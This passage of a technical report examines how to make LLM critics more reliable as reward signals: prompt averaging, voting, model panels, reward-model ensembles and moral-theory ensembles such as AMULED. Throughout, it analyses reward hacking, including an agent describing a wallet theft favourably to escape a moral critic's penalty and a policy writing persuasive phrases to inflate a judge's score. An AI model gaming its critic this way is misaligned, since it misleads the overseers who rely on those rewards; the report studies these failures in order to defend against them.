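Training Gemma-2-27B on the judge's scores also lowered its accuracy on 200 moral test questions from 78.0% to 66.5%, a drop that resembles the fable result at Google DeepMind. The judge's biases can't be the whole explanation, because a version rewarded directly for moral actions, with no scoring of its reasoning, also ended at 66.5%. The smaller Gemma model lost no accuracy under either reward.

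## Does averaging over several prompts help?

A designer who distrusts a single verdict can ask the critic several times, with the same prompt or different ones, and combine the answers. This reduces error that varies between answers but leaves any error they all share, which an agent can still learn to exploit.

### The variance of an average

Suppose the critic gives K verdicts on an action. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two verdicts have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of K variances, each σ², and K(K − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², so

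variance of the average = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²]/K² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

With eight verdicts and a correlation of ρ = 0.7 between them, the variance of the average is 0.7 + 0.3/8, or about 0.74, times that of a single verdict, a reduction of only 26%. Eight independent verdicts would reduce it by 87.5%. Adding more verdicts barely helps, because the variance can't fall below ρ times that of a single verdict. Even a thousand verdicts would reduce it by only about 30%.

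ρ depends on both the critic and how the designer obtains the verdicts. A verdict's error has a part c that the critic makes under every template, parts b and u that depend on the template, and sampling noise ε. Suppose the squared error averages 1 over many cases and templates, with 0.5 from c, 0.2 from b and u, and 0.3 from ε. Repeated calls to one prompt share everything except ε, so ρ is 0.7. Calls that each use a different template share only c, so ρ is 0.5. Averaging eight calls therefore reduces the variance to 0.56 if each uses a different template, compared with 0.74 if they all use the same prompt.

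### Averaging and voting

Averaging yes/no verdicts makes the penalty steadier but doesn't change its expected size. If the critic errs on 20% of its verdicts in either direction and the norm weight λ is 2, the effective penalty is 1.2, whether it is computed from one verdict or from the share of "wrong" verdicts among five. Averaging five independent verdicts reduces the penalty's standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.36.

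A majority vote can restore much of the penalty lost to wrong verdicts. If five independent verdicts are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are, which has probability 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003, or 5.8%. Youden's index J then rises from 0.60 to 0.88, and the effective penalty from 1.2 to about 1.8. But if all five verdicts share the same error, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time and J stays at 0.60.

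*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calculates what happens between these extremes by giving each case its own chance of a correct verdict. These chances follow a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the accuracy of a single verdict and s = 1/ρ − 1. The table applies the paper's formula to five verdicts that are each 80% accurate.

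| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the average (one verdict = 1) | Error rate of a majority vote | J after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.8% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 9.8% | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 15.0% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 17.9% | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 19.3% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 20.0% | 0.60 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes most of the benefit of voting. Voting can also do harm, because it amplifies the critic's existing tendency on each case. Suppose the critic errs 4% of the time on three quarters of the cases and 68% of the time on the rest, which again makes 20% overall. A vote of five almost eliminates errors on the first group but raises the error rate on the second to 81%, so the overall rate rises slightly to 20.3%.

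This matters when an agent writes its own account. In the wallet example, the critic judged the plain account of the theft "wrong" 90% of the time and the favourable one 40% of the time, so at λ = 2 the favourable wording raised the reward by 1.0 on average. With a vote over five calls to the same prompt, the two rates become 99% and 32%, and the gain rises to 1.35. Averaging the five verdicts leaves it at 1.0. A vote over many calls acts much like setting the temperature to zero, since both return whichever verdict is more likely.

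### Repeating the same prompt

Averaging repeated calls removes only sampling noise. The strongest evidence that it helps comes from general judging. Lail and Markham used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three worse ones. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10, and they counted a question as correct only if the good answer scored highest without a tie. Going from one call to eight raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and cut ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. Three calls gave about 70% of the gain.

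Much of that gain depends on counting every tie as a failure. If the tie rate covers every question without a single winner, subtraction shows that the judge preferred a worse answer outright on 7.9% of questions with one call and on 14.0% with eight. On balance, about six in ten of the broken ties went the right way. If each tie had counted as half right, accuracy would have risen only from 81.9% to 83.8%. Breaking ties is still useful in itself for training.

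Results were less favourable for yes/no choices. Yang, Hou and Yang took repeated votes from the same judge at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

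That small judge is a poor example because it is right less than half the time on these questions, so even five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy, to about 43%. Across all the juries, predictions that assumed independent votes differed from the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second benchmark, compared with 0.8 and 0.4 for predictions that included the correlation between votes.

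The two studies are compatible. A score from 1 to 10 rounds the judge's opinion coarsely, and averaging several scores recovers some of the lost detail. Averaging recovers no such detail from a judge that picks the same option on nearly every call.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked how many calls it takes to get a stable verdict. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. The order of the two answers was random on each call, so this figure probably includes some position bias as well as retest noise. The majority of three calls matched the majority of all 50 about 90% of the time, and eleven calls were needed to match it 95% of the time. On the less stable half of the questions, even 50 calls weren't enough to reach 95%. The 50-call majority can also be wrong, so matching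 it doesn't show that a verdict is correct.

A designer who runs the critic on their own hardware may not need repeated calls. If the verdict is a single token, the critic's probabilities for "wrong" and "acceptable" give the average of infinitely many calls. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early demonstration of training a chat assistant on another model's verdicts, used these probabilities as labels and reported much better results than with hard labels of 0 or 1.

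This shortcut doesn't work after written reasoning, because by then the model has usually reached one answer and the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In *Constitutional AI*, averaging the probabilities from five samples of reasoning gave a further small boost in accuracy on test questions. For training labels, the team used a single sample and limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

Reasoning also seems to increase the noise that repeating a prompt can remove. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* as the probability that two calls with the same prompt disagree. For Gemma 4 31B on 32 questions, turning reasoning on raised that probability from 1.3% to 9.3%.

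### Rewording the prompt

Averaging over paraphrases of the template reduces sampling noise and also errors specific to one wording, provided the paraphrases don't share those errors. Whether this works better than repeating one prompt depends on the judge. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 judges decide 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction, and ran each wording twice. They could then subtract a judge's disagreement with itself on the same wording from its disagreement across wordings.

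Averaged over judges, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when the task was to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The drop was 5.7 points for judging whether a statement is factually correct, 4.5 for which answer people prefer and 3.4 for which passage is more relevant. Seven of the judges come from one company, and after Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for such ties, only the drops for coherence and factual correctness clearly exceeded their threshold of 2 points. No independent reader checked that the paired wordings mean the same, so part of the drop could reflect real differences in meaning.

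Whether to average over repeated calls or paraphrases depends on the judge. On coherence, Llama 3 8B gave identical ratings every time the prompt was repeated, but only 66.8% of its ratings stayed the same after rewording. Repeated calls would therefore waste money, while paraphrases would expose much of its instability. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept 67.0% of its ratings on a plain rerun and 61.6% after rewording, so most of its instability was noise that repetition could reduce.

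For critics that give scores, the prompts can also vary how the score definitions are listed. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran five judges at temperature 0 and changed only the scoring instructions. Listing the definitions from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5 changed 20–24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the benchmark, and 32–46% of the scores of the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing the numerals with letter grades changed 18–20% of GPT-4o's scores. Most changes were by one point. Li and colleagues didn't subtract the changes that would occur from rerunning the same prompt, which temperature 0 reduces but doesn't always eliminate. In Yagubyan's tests at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini differed from its majority verdict 7.9% of the time.

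Lowering the temperature can make a critic's verdicts depend more on how its prompt is worded. Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on 40 questions with 48 wordings and both orders of the answers. They split the variation in its verdicts into parts due to wording, order, their interaction, and noise between repeated calls. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the noise from 0.354 to 0.006 but raised the part due to wording from 0.011 to 0.054.

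If a critic says "wrong" 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under another at temperature 1, then at temperature 0 it always says "wrong" under the first and never under the second. Each wording gives consistent verdicts, but the two always disagree. A designer who lowers the temperature to make a critic more consistent therefore has more reason to vary the prompt.

Feng and colleagues also show that noise between calls can easily be mistaken for an effect of wording. They labeled copies of the same text as if they were different prompts and called Qwen twice with each copy. The usual calculation gave a prompt effect of 0.041, although there was none. After they corrected for noise, the estimate was −0.005.

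### Swapping the order

Asking with the options in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes position bias. It also reduces sampling noise, because it takes two calls. It doesn't remove the effects of wording, or a bias towards the affirmative answer, since that bias appears in both orders.

Averaging over both option orders removes the order bias but may leave little usable signal. If a critic always picks the option printed first, it returns "wrong" in one order and "acceptable" in the other, so every action gets half the penalty and the average shows only that the critic had no usable verdict. Feng and colleagues found this often with Qwen at temperature 0. They made four calls, using two wordings in both orders, and 38.75% of the votes were tied two against two, compared with 19.06% at temperature 1. Over five rounds of data collection, all four calls had picked the first option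 in 905 of 929 such ties.

Majority voting is a poor way to combine the two orders because votes can tie. Suppose a critic is right every time the correct option comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second, or 60% overall. In four calls, two in each order, the correct option wins a majority with probability 36% and ties with probability 64%. With a critic that has no position bias and is right 60% of the time, the correct option would win a majority more often, 47.5% of the time, but would sometimes lose outright. Using the share of votes as the reward avoids this problem, because both critics give the correct option 60% of the votes on average and the designer needn't decide how to treat ties.

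With four calls, a designer can use two wordings in both orders, or four wordings with two in each order. Both plans cancel the average effect of position. Feng and colleagues prove that four wordings give the smaller expected squared error exactly when the effect of wording, averaged over both orders, exceeds the interaction between wording and order. The choice mattered little in ten settings, where the plan they picked in advance came within 1.77 points of the accuracy of either plan.

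### Varying the principle

A designer can vary the principle a prompt appeals to rather than its wording, asking in one prompt which answer does less harm and in another which a wise and friendly person would give. In *Constitutional AI*, a language model compared pairs of answers to provocative requests and chose the less harmful one. The team wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each of 182,831 comparisons. They then trained a preference model on these choices and on people's judgments of helpfulness, and used its scores for single answers as the reward.

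People often call this an ensemble over principles, though the critic never judged the same pair under all 16. The averaging happened when the preference model fitted one scoring rule to labels made under different principles. The paper reports that this gave "notably more robust" behaviour than using one principle for every label, but it gives no measurements. For an earlier stage, where the model revised its own answers, the paper reports that using more principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores.

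Mixing principles did not prevent exploitation of the preference model either. Overtrained assistants became overly harsh or ended replies to most hostile requests with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model presumably rewarded such phrases whichever principle had produced the labels, as one would expect if all the principles shared the error. Rewriting some of the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

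Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, still drew principles at random, from a set of four for each trait they wanted to discourage, such as a stated desire for power. They also trained a preference model on instructions that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". It was slightly worse at discouraging the listed traits than the model trained on specific principles.

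Prompts that appeal to different moral principles may properly get different verdicts. Keeping a very rich person's lost wallet might do almost no harm and still be dishonest. Averaging the verdicts from prompts about harm and prompts about honesty reduces errors specific to either wording, but it also changes the question to a blend of the two, weighted by how many prompts appeal to each principle. The same problem arises on a larger scale when prompts appeal to different moral theories.

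How a designer combines the principles also affects the verdict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and Findeis (2026) compared two ways of applying lists of principles extracted from people's preferences between chat answers. In one, a language model judged with all the principles in view. In the other, the verdict was a majority vote over the principles. With the same principles, the two methods agreed 73% of the time. Refining the principles raised this to 78%.

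### What is known for moral verdicts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from judges of helpfulness, accuracy or writing. Two of Yagubyan's 29 questions are about ethics. On those two, one judge never departed from its majority verdict, and the other departed from it 27% of the time. In Lail and Markham's results, the "Safety" questions in RewardBench 2, which are about refusing harmful requests, come closest to testing a norm. Using eight calls raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on them from 87.3% to 92.1%.

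Studies of moral verdicts show how much the verdicts vary across prompts, but not that averaging them gives a better verdict. Huang's acceptability ratings varied far more between versions of the prompt than between reruns of one version, so averaging over versions could remove much of the variation and averaging over reruns only a little. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaging over all 24 versions would cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to about 0.03 if their errors were independent.

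The average still depends on which prompts go into it. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions for judging Reddit disputes, the verdicts that reversed mostly moved in the narrator's favour. An ensemble with more prompts that favour the narrator would be more lenient, and their data don't show which mixture is right. For GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, the three structured prompts disagreed on 32–41% of the sampled disputes, which a vote would have had to resolve.

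Some moral errors clearly survive rewording. In Blandfort and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 kept shifting away from a user's preference across rewordings of the prompt. Swapping the order also has a drawback, since the small Google model that compared moral arguments in both orders left a third of the pairs undecided.

None of these studies trains an agent on a prompt ensemble's moral verdicts, or checks whether the ensemble agrees with people more often than its best single prompt does. The variance formula holds for any subject, but how much averaging helps depends on ρ, and its value for moral critics is unknown. A designer could estimate ρ by collecting human verdicts on a few hundred cases and measuring how often two templates err on the same ones.

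### What several calls cost

A modest training run of 200 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt, needs 102,400 verdicts, or 819,200 calls at eight calls per verdict. The price rises more slowly than the number of calls if the provider charges for the input once and returns several answers to it. In Lail and Markham's experiment, eight calls to GPT-5.4 cost five times as much as one. Eight reworded prompts would cost about eight times as much as one, because each is a new input.

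Several calls to a smaller model may be better value. Eight calls to GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as a single call to GPT-5.4 and were 79.2% accurate, compared with 71.7%. Eight calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8% at 1.3 times the cost. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters for the type of question raised GPT-5.4's single-call accuracy by 3 points at almost no extra cost. Making extra calls only for doubtful answers worked less well, because the spread of a judge's scores only weakly predicted its mistakes.

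Drawing one template at random for each reward, as *Constitutional AI* did with its principles, varies the prompt without extra model calls. Each reward is as noisy as before, but its expected value equals the average over all the templates. The agent meets similar situations many times during training, so the errors specific to each template average out.

With GRPO, it makes sense to draw one template per group of answers rather than one per answer. A template's general leniency then cancels within the group, whereas with separate draws an answer can score higher just because it was graded with a lenient template. This also fits Plesner and colleagues' finding that errors shared by a whole group did less damage than errors affecting single answers.

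Random templates also make a quirk of one template harder to exploit. Suppose there are eight templates, and the favourable account of the wallet theft lowers the chance of "wrong" from 90% to 40% under only one of them. The average chance is then 84%. At λ = 2, the theft raises the agent's total reward only if that average is below 60%, so the agent gains nothing by learning to give the favourable account. If the account works on five of the eight templates, the average falls to 59% and the theft raises the total reward again. Paraphrases that differ only in a few words will probably share most of their weaknesses, so eight of them may protect the reward little better than one.

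## Do several models or several moral theories help more than several prompts?

A different model might avoid mistakes that one model makes under every wording of a prompt, and the same model might avoid some of them when it reasons from a different moral theory. Developers have tried both approaches, but have tested panels of models almost entirely on non-moral questions.

### Nine judges and two votes

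Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent different models are. The panel of nine models from seven developers included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and judged 1,000 items from each of four collections. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses explains a situation better, and RewardBench asks which of two answers is better. For the first three collections, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

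If the errors of K judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent votes. On MNLI ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. This is the variance formula for an average turned upside down. Five judges would already be worth 1.95 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391, or 2.6.

| Task | ρ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges |
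|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. On MNLI, pairs from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 votes. Asking for written reasoning lowered that number to 1.94.

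Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that people also disagree about. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Suppose a critic polls nine models, each of which gets 80% of its verdicts right. With independent errors, a majority vote would be wrong 2% of the time, and Youden's index J would rise from 0.60 to 0.96. With a correlation ρ of 0.391, the model of correlated votes used earlier for prompt ensembles gives an error rate of about 16% and a J of 0.68. At a norm weight λ of 2, nine calls would then raise the effective penalty for taking the wallet from 1.2 to about 1.4. Nobody has measured ρ for a panel judging agents' actions, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

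### Why better voting rules recovered little

Weighting votes by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2% on MNLI, where the nine judges were all between 64% and 72% accurate. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree, without knowing the answers. It scored 70.7%, probably because judges that make the same mistakes agree with one another and so look reliable. Across the four tasks, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that chose weights to offset the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

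All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and no voting rule can correct those. On another 659, the judges disagreed and at least one was right, but the votes alone often pointed to the wrong label.

The best single judge is a demanding baseline, because a designer needs correct answers to find out which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat the average member by 4.5 points, which is the more relevant figure for a designer who would otherwise pick a critic by reputation. A designer with a few hundred human verdicts could pick the best judge and make one call instead of nine.

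### Where panels did better

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, were more favourable to panels. They had ten recent reasoning models rate how positive or how toxic sentences were. Each model used three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, giving 120 judge designs per task. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence. On a scale from 1 to 7, a design's average score differed from the people's average by 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Combining three judges that used different models cut the deviation by 37% and 35%, respectively.

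If the judges' overall biases were independent and equally likely to be high or low, combining three judges would cut the deviation by about 42% (1 − 1/√3). So their overall biases seem to have had little in common, since some models rated high and others low. Kohli instead measured whether judges go wrong on the same items. The two results don't conflict, because a panel can cancel out its members' general strictness and leniency while its members still misjudge the same cases.

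Vaugrante and Hagendorff also directly compare changing the model with changing the prompt, which few studies do. Their judges saw 600 answers to difficult exam questions, together with the correct answers, and marked each one right or wrong. Two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 4.1% of answers, compared with 2.5% for designs that differed only in prompt detail. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, these rates rose to 36.5% and 17.5%. Changing the model therefore produced about twice as much disagreement on ambiguous answers, but this variety helps only if the added verdicts are often right.

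When Gemini 3.7 Flash made an error, it was almost always by accepting a wrong answer. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect something close to self-preference. A developer who trains an agent against a critic from the same model family may also risk having the critic accept wrong answers.

### Taking turns

Running every judge on every answer is expensive. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models take turns, so each answer needs one call. Zhu and colleagues split a benchmark score into the difficulty of the question, variation between a model's answers, each judge's offset from the panel's average, and leftover noise. For answers by Llama 3.3 70B on a chat benchmark, the variances of the last three were 0.238, 0.503 and 1.130. The variance per call is then

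- random judge for each answer: 0.238 + 0.503 + 1.130 = 1.87
- judges in rotation: 0.238 + 1.130 = 1.37
- all five judges on each answer: 5 × 0.238 + 1.130 = 2.32

Rotating the judges removes the offsets because each judge appears equally often and the offsets add up to zero. Asking all five judges about every answer also removes them, but the same budget then covers only a fifth as many answers.

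With five calls per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of resampled trials. Rotating among the judges lowered that to 20%. These rates are measured against the panel's own average, which, as Zhu and colleagues point out, still contains any bias that all five judges share.

In GRPO training, the judge should change between groups, not within them, for the same reason as with prompt templates. A mistake peculiar to one model then affects only a fifth of the groups. Where a judge's leniency doesn't cancel out, as on long walks through the simulated town, rotating judges would bring the total number of false alarms to the panel's average.

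### Ensembles of reward models

Earlier, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger argued that combining several reward models trained on people's preferences effectively limits reward hacking. A designer can use the models' average score or their lowest score as the reward. With the average, a policy gains reward by fooling even one model, whereas with the lowest score it gains little until it has fooled them all.

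Pessimism penalizes good behavior more often. Suppose three critics judge independently, and the agent is penalized if any of them returns the verdict "wrong". Each condemns a plainly described theft 90% of the time and wrongly flags leaving the wallet 10% of the time. If a different account of the theft lowers one critic's rate to 40%, the agent is still penalized 99% of the time, whereas averaging the verdicts would give an average penalty of 73% of the full size. But an agent that leaves the wallet is penalized 27% of the time, up from 10% with a single critic.

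Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion than Coste and colleagues. They used human preference labels instead of synthetic ones, and compared ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds reduced over-optimisation, but several real reward hacks survived in both because all the members made similar errors.

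*UMM-RM* (2025) describes later designs that put several scoring heads on one shared network, average the parameters of several reward models, or send each prompt to specialised parts of a larger model. Sharing a network saves money but probably makes the ensemble members' errors more alike.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) is the clearest recent test with chat models as judges. Rentschler and Roberts trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics problems. The reward was the log-probability that a judge, without seeing the correct answer, would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" At first the model judged itself, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as when it was trained on the true answers.

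When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and to repeat its final answer. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four judges, adding Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again, because the policy learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges scored highly.

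Averaging log-probabilities is already a fairly pessimistic rule. If three judges give "Yes" a 90% chance and a fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but the average of the logs corresponds to 29%. Even so, one dissenting judge was evidently not enough to stop the policy.

Telling the judge the true answer for 1% of the training problems prevented most of the damage, and telling it the answer for 10% kept accuracy stable. A moral critic has no answer key, but designers could write answers for clear cases, such as a theft in front of the owner. In a training run with 12,800 prompts, 1% is only 128 cases. It is unknown whether agents trained on moral verdicts would need more, since nobody can write answers for the hard cases.

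### Several moral theories

Asking one model to judge from several moral theories addresses moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is right rather than about the facts. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) describes a standard rule for it, maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each action, one multiplies each theory's score by one's confidence in that theory and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total.

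Suppose somebody has 70% confidence in a theory that scores keeping a very rich person's wallet at +1 and 30% in a theory that scores it at −10, while both score leaving it at 0. Weighting each score by confidence and adding the results gives keeping it a total of 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the rule favours leaving it. If the stricter theory used a scale ten times smaller, the total would be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the rule would favour keeping it. Neither theory settles which scale is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents in simple environments to act under this kind of uncertainty. They found that it could curb the extreme behaviour that comes from commitment to a single theory, but they note that trading off incomparable rewards remains difficult.

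AMULED, by Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, uses a language model's judgments under five theories as a reward. It works as follows:

- A base agent learns its task from the task reward alone.
- A program describes the current situation in text. GPT-4o-mini, at temperature 0, judges it five times, from the viewpoints of consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics.
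- Each viewpoint spreads its belief over the available actions, and the program merges the five sets of beliefs into one probability per action.
- A copy of the base agent trains further. Its reward is the merged probability of the action it takes, minus a penalty for departing from the base agent's behaviour.

Since every theory has the same total belief to distribute, none can dominate by using bigger numbers. But a theory also can't express that one action is monstrous and another only slightly worse.

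### How AMULED merges the beliefs

The merging method comes from combining readings of several sensors. It measures how far apart two viewpoints are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D = H((m₁ + m₂)/2) − ½H(m₁) − ½H(m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two sets of beliefs and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly belief is spread. Suppose the deontological viewpoint puts 90% on leaving the wallet and 10% on taking it, and the consequentialist one is split evenly. The entropies are 0.47 and 1, and that of their average (70% to 30%) is 0.88, so D = 0.88 − 0.735, or about 0.15. It would be 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for two viewpoints that were certain of different actions.

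The method gives less weight to viewpoints far from the others, and also adjusts for how much information each contains. This makes sense for sensors, because one that disagrees with the rest is probably broken. But a moral theory may differ from the others because it is the only one that takes a particular victim into account, and the method still gives it less weight.

Dempster's rule then combines the evidence. When every belief concerns a single action, the rule multiplies the beliefs and rescales them to add up to 1. If five sources each assign 60% to leaving the wallet and 40% to taking it, the combined belief in leaving it is 0.6⁵/(0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or 88%. The 88% is justified only if the sources are independent, and in AMULED all five are the same language model. A slight preference that the model shows under every theory therefore becomes a strong reward.

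### What AMULED achieved

Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED in two small environments. In Finding Milk, a robot crosses an 8 by 8 grid to reach milk. It should pass through the cells of five crying babies, which calms them, and avoid waking six sleeping ones. In Driving and Rescuing, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, change lanes rarely and pick up grandmothers trapped in traffic.

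According to the abstract of a later version of the paper, AMULED attended to 63.1% more crying babies and disturbed 60.3% fewer sleeping ones, while its paths became 5.1% longer. In the driving task it rescued 38.4% more grandmothers and had fewer collisions than agents trained on synthetic "human" feedback, which came from programmed policies that followed ethical rules. A hand-written reward still did best in Finding Milk, but in the driving task it made the car chase grandmothers, with many collisions and lane changes.

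Some failures came from the language model's poor spatial reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's output sometimes correctly placed a sleeping baby to the right and described waking it as wrong, but the model still went right, although going up would have brought it just as close to the milk. Compared with majority voting, the highest single belief and a plain average, the merging method did best on most measures but not on lane changes. The consequentialist viewpoint alone favoured inaction and led to fewer grandmothers being rescued.

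When prompted only to be moral, the model woke more sleeping babies and calmed fewer crying ones than it did under the named theories. This is the best evidence that theories help, but the gain could come from asking five times or from the more detailed instructions. A fair test would compare five theories with five paraphrases of the simple prompt, which Dubey and colleagues didn't do.

The environments also contain little moral disagreement. The designers decided in advance that waking babies is bad and rescuing grandmothers is good, so success means matching those goals. Dubey and colleagues leave comparison with people's judgments to future work, and they recommend the method only for routine, low-stakes uses. They didn't reword the prompts, so the results don't show how much the rewards depend on phrasing.

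### Two kinds of disagreement

A critic's verdicts can split because the case is morally contested or because the model is sensitive to phrasing, and a designer can't tell which from a single set of votes. The designer can separate the two causes by asking for a verdict under each moral theory in several wordings.

Suppose five theories judge a case under four wordings each, and 12 of the 20 verdicts are "wrong". If three theories say "wrong" under all four wordings and the other two never do, all the variation lies between theories, and paraphrasing won't resolve it. If the five theories instead say "wrong" under 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 of the four wordings, only about 6% of the variation lies between theories, which is less than chance would usually produce. The rest comes from the wording or from retest noise, and repeating each prompt would show how much comes from each. A reward based on the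 average verdict would treat both cases alike, because the average is 60% "wrong" in each.

The same design works with different models in place of theories. Stable disagreement between models is some evidence that a case is contested, but it may only reflect how companies trained them. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, most models were uncertain about ambiguous dilemmas, but some clearly preferred one action. Among the models with clear preferences, the open-source ones agreed with one another, and so did the commercial ones. A panel's verdict on such a dilemma could therefore depend on how many open-source and commercial models it contains.

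A critic's confidence is a poor substitute for this comparison. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) finds that language models asked to allocate donor kidneys express indecision far less often than people do. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) warns that models which always give a verdict can do well on standard tests and still fail where a careful judge would ask for more information. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues made models less certain in moral dilemmas, and the models' decisions moved closer to people's. That makes the models' uncertainty more human-like on average but doesn't show which cases are contested.

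### Withholding the penalty or asking a person

Dropping the penalty whenever the judges disagree can let an agent gain reward from misconduct. Suppose nine independent judges each condemn a plainly described theft 90% of the time, and the agent is penalized only if all nine condemn it. That happens 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so at λ = 2 the average penalty is 0.77, less than the 1 point the wallet is worth. Correlated judges would agree more often, but an agent that writes its own account of the theft would still need to persuade only one of the nine to avoid the penalty.

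A safer rule is to drop contested attempts from training. The agent then gains nothing from splitting the panel, because it doesn't learn from those attempts. The drawback is that its conduct in contested cases stays roughly as it was before training, apart from what it learns from clearer cases.

When the disagreement is moral, it is better to ask a person, because someone accountable then decides. If the wording caused the disagreement, it takes less work to rewrite the description or add more wordings first. People can also judge only a limited number of cases. Kohli's judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 MNLI items, and at that rate a run with 102,400 verdicts would send about 70,000 to people. A designer could require more disagreement before sending a case to a person, or have people judge a sample and train on those answers.

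Human reviewers should check some verdicts on which every judge agrees, as well as the contested ones. Kohli's nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous and 63.1% when any of them dissented, so disagreement does identify doubtful cases. But they were still wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02%. Reviewing only the contested verdicts would miss these errors.
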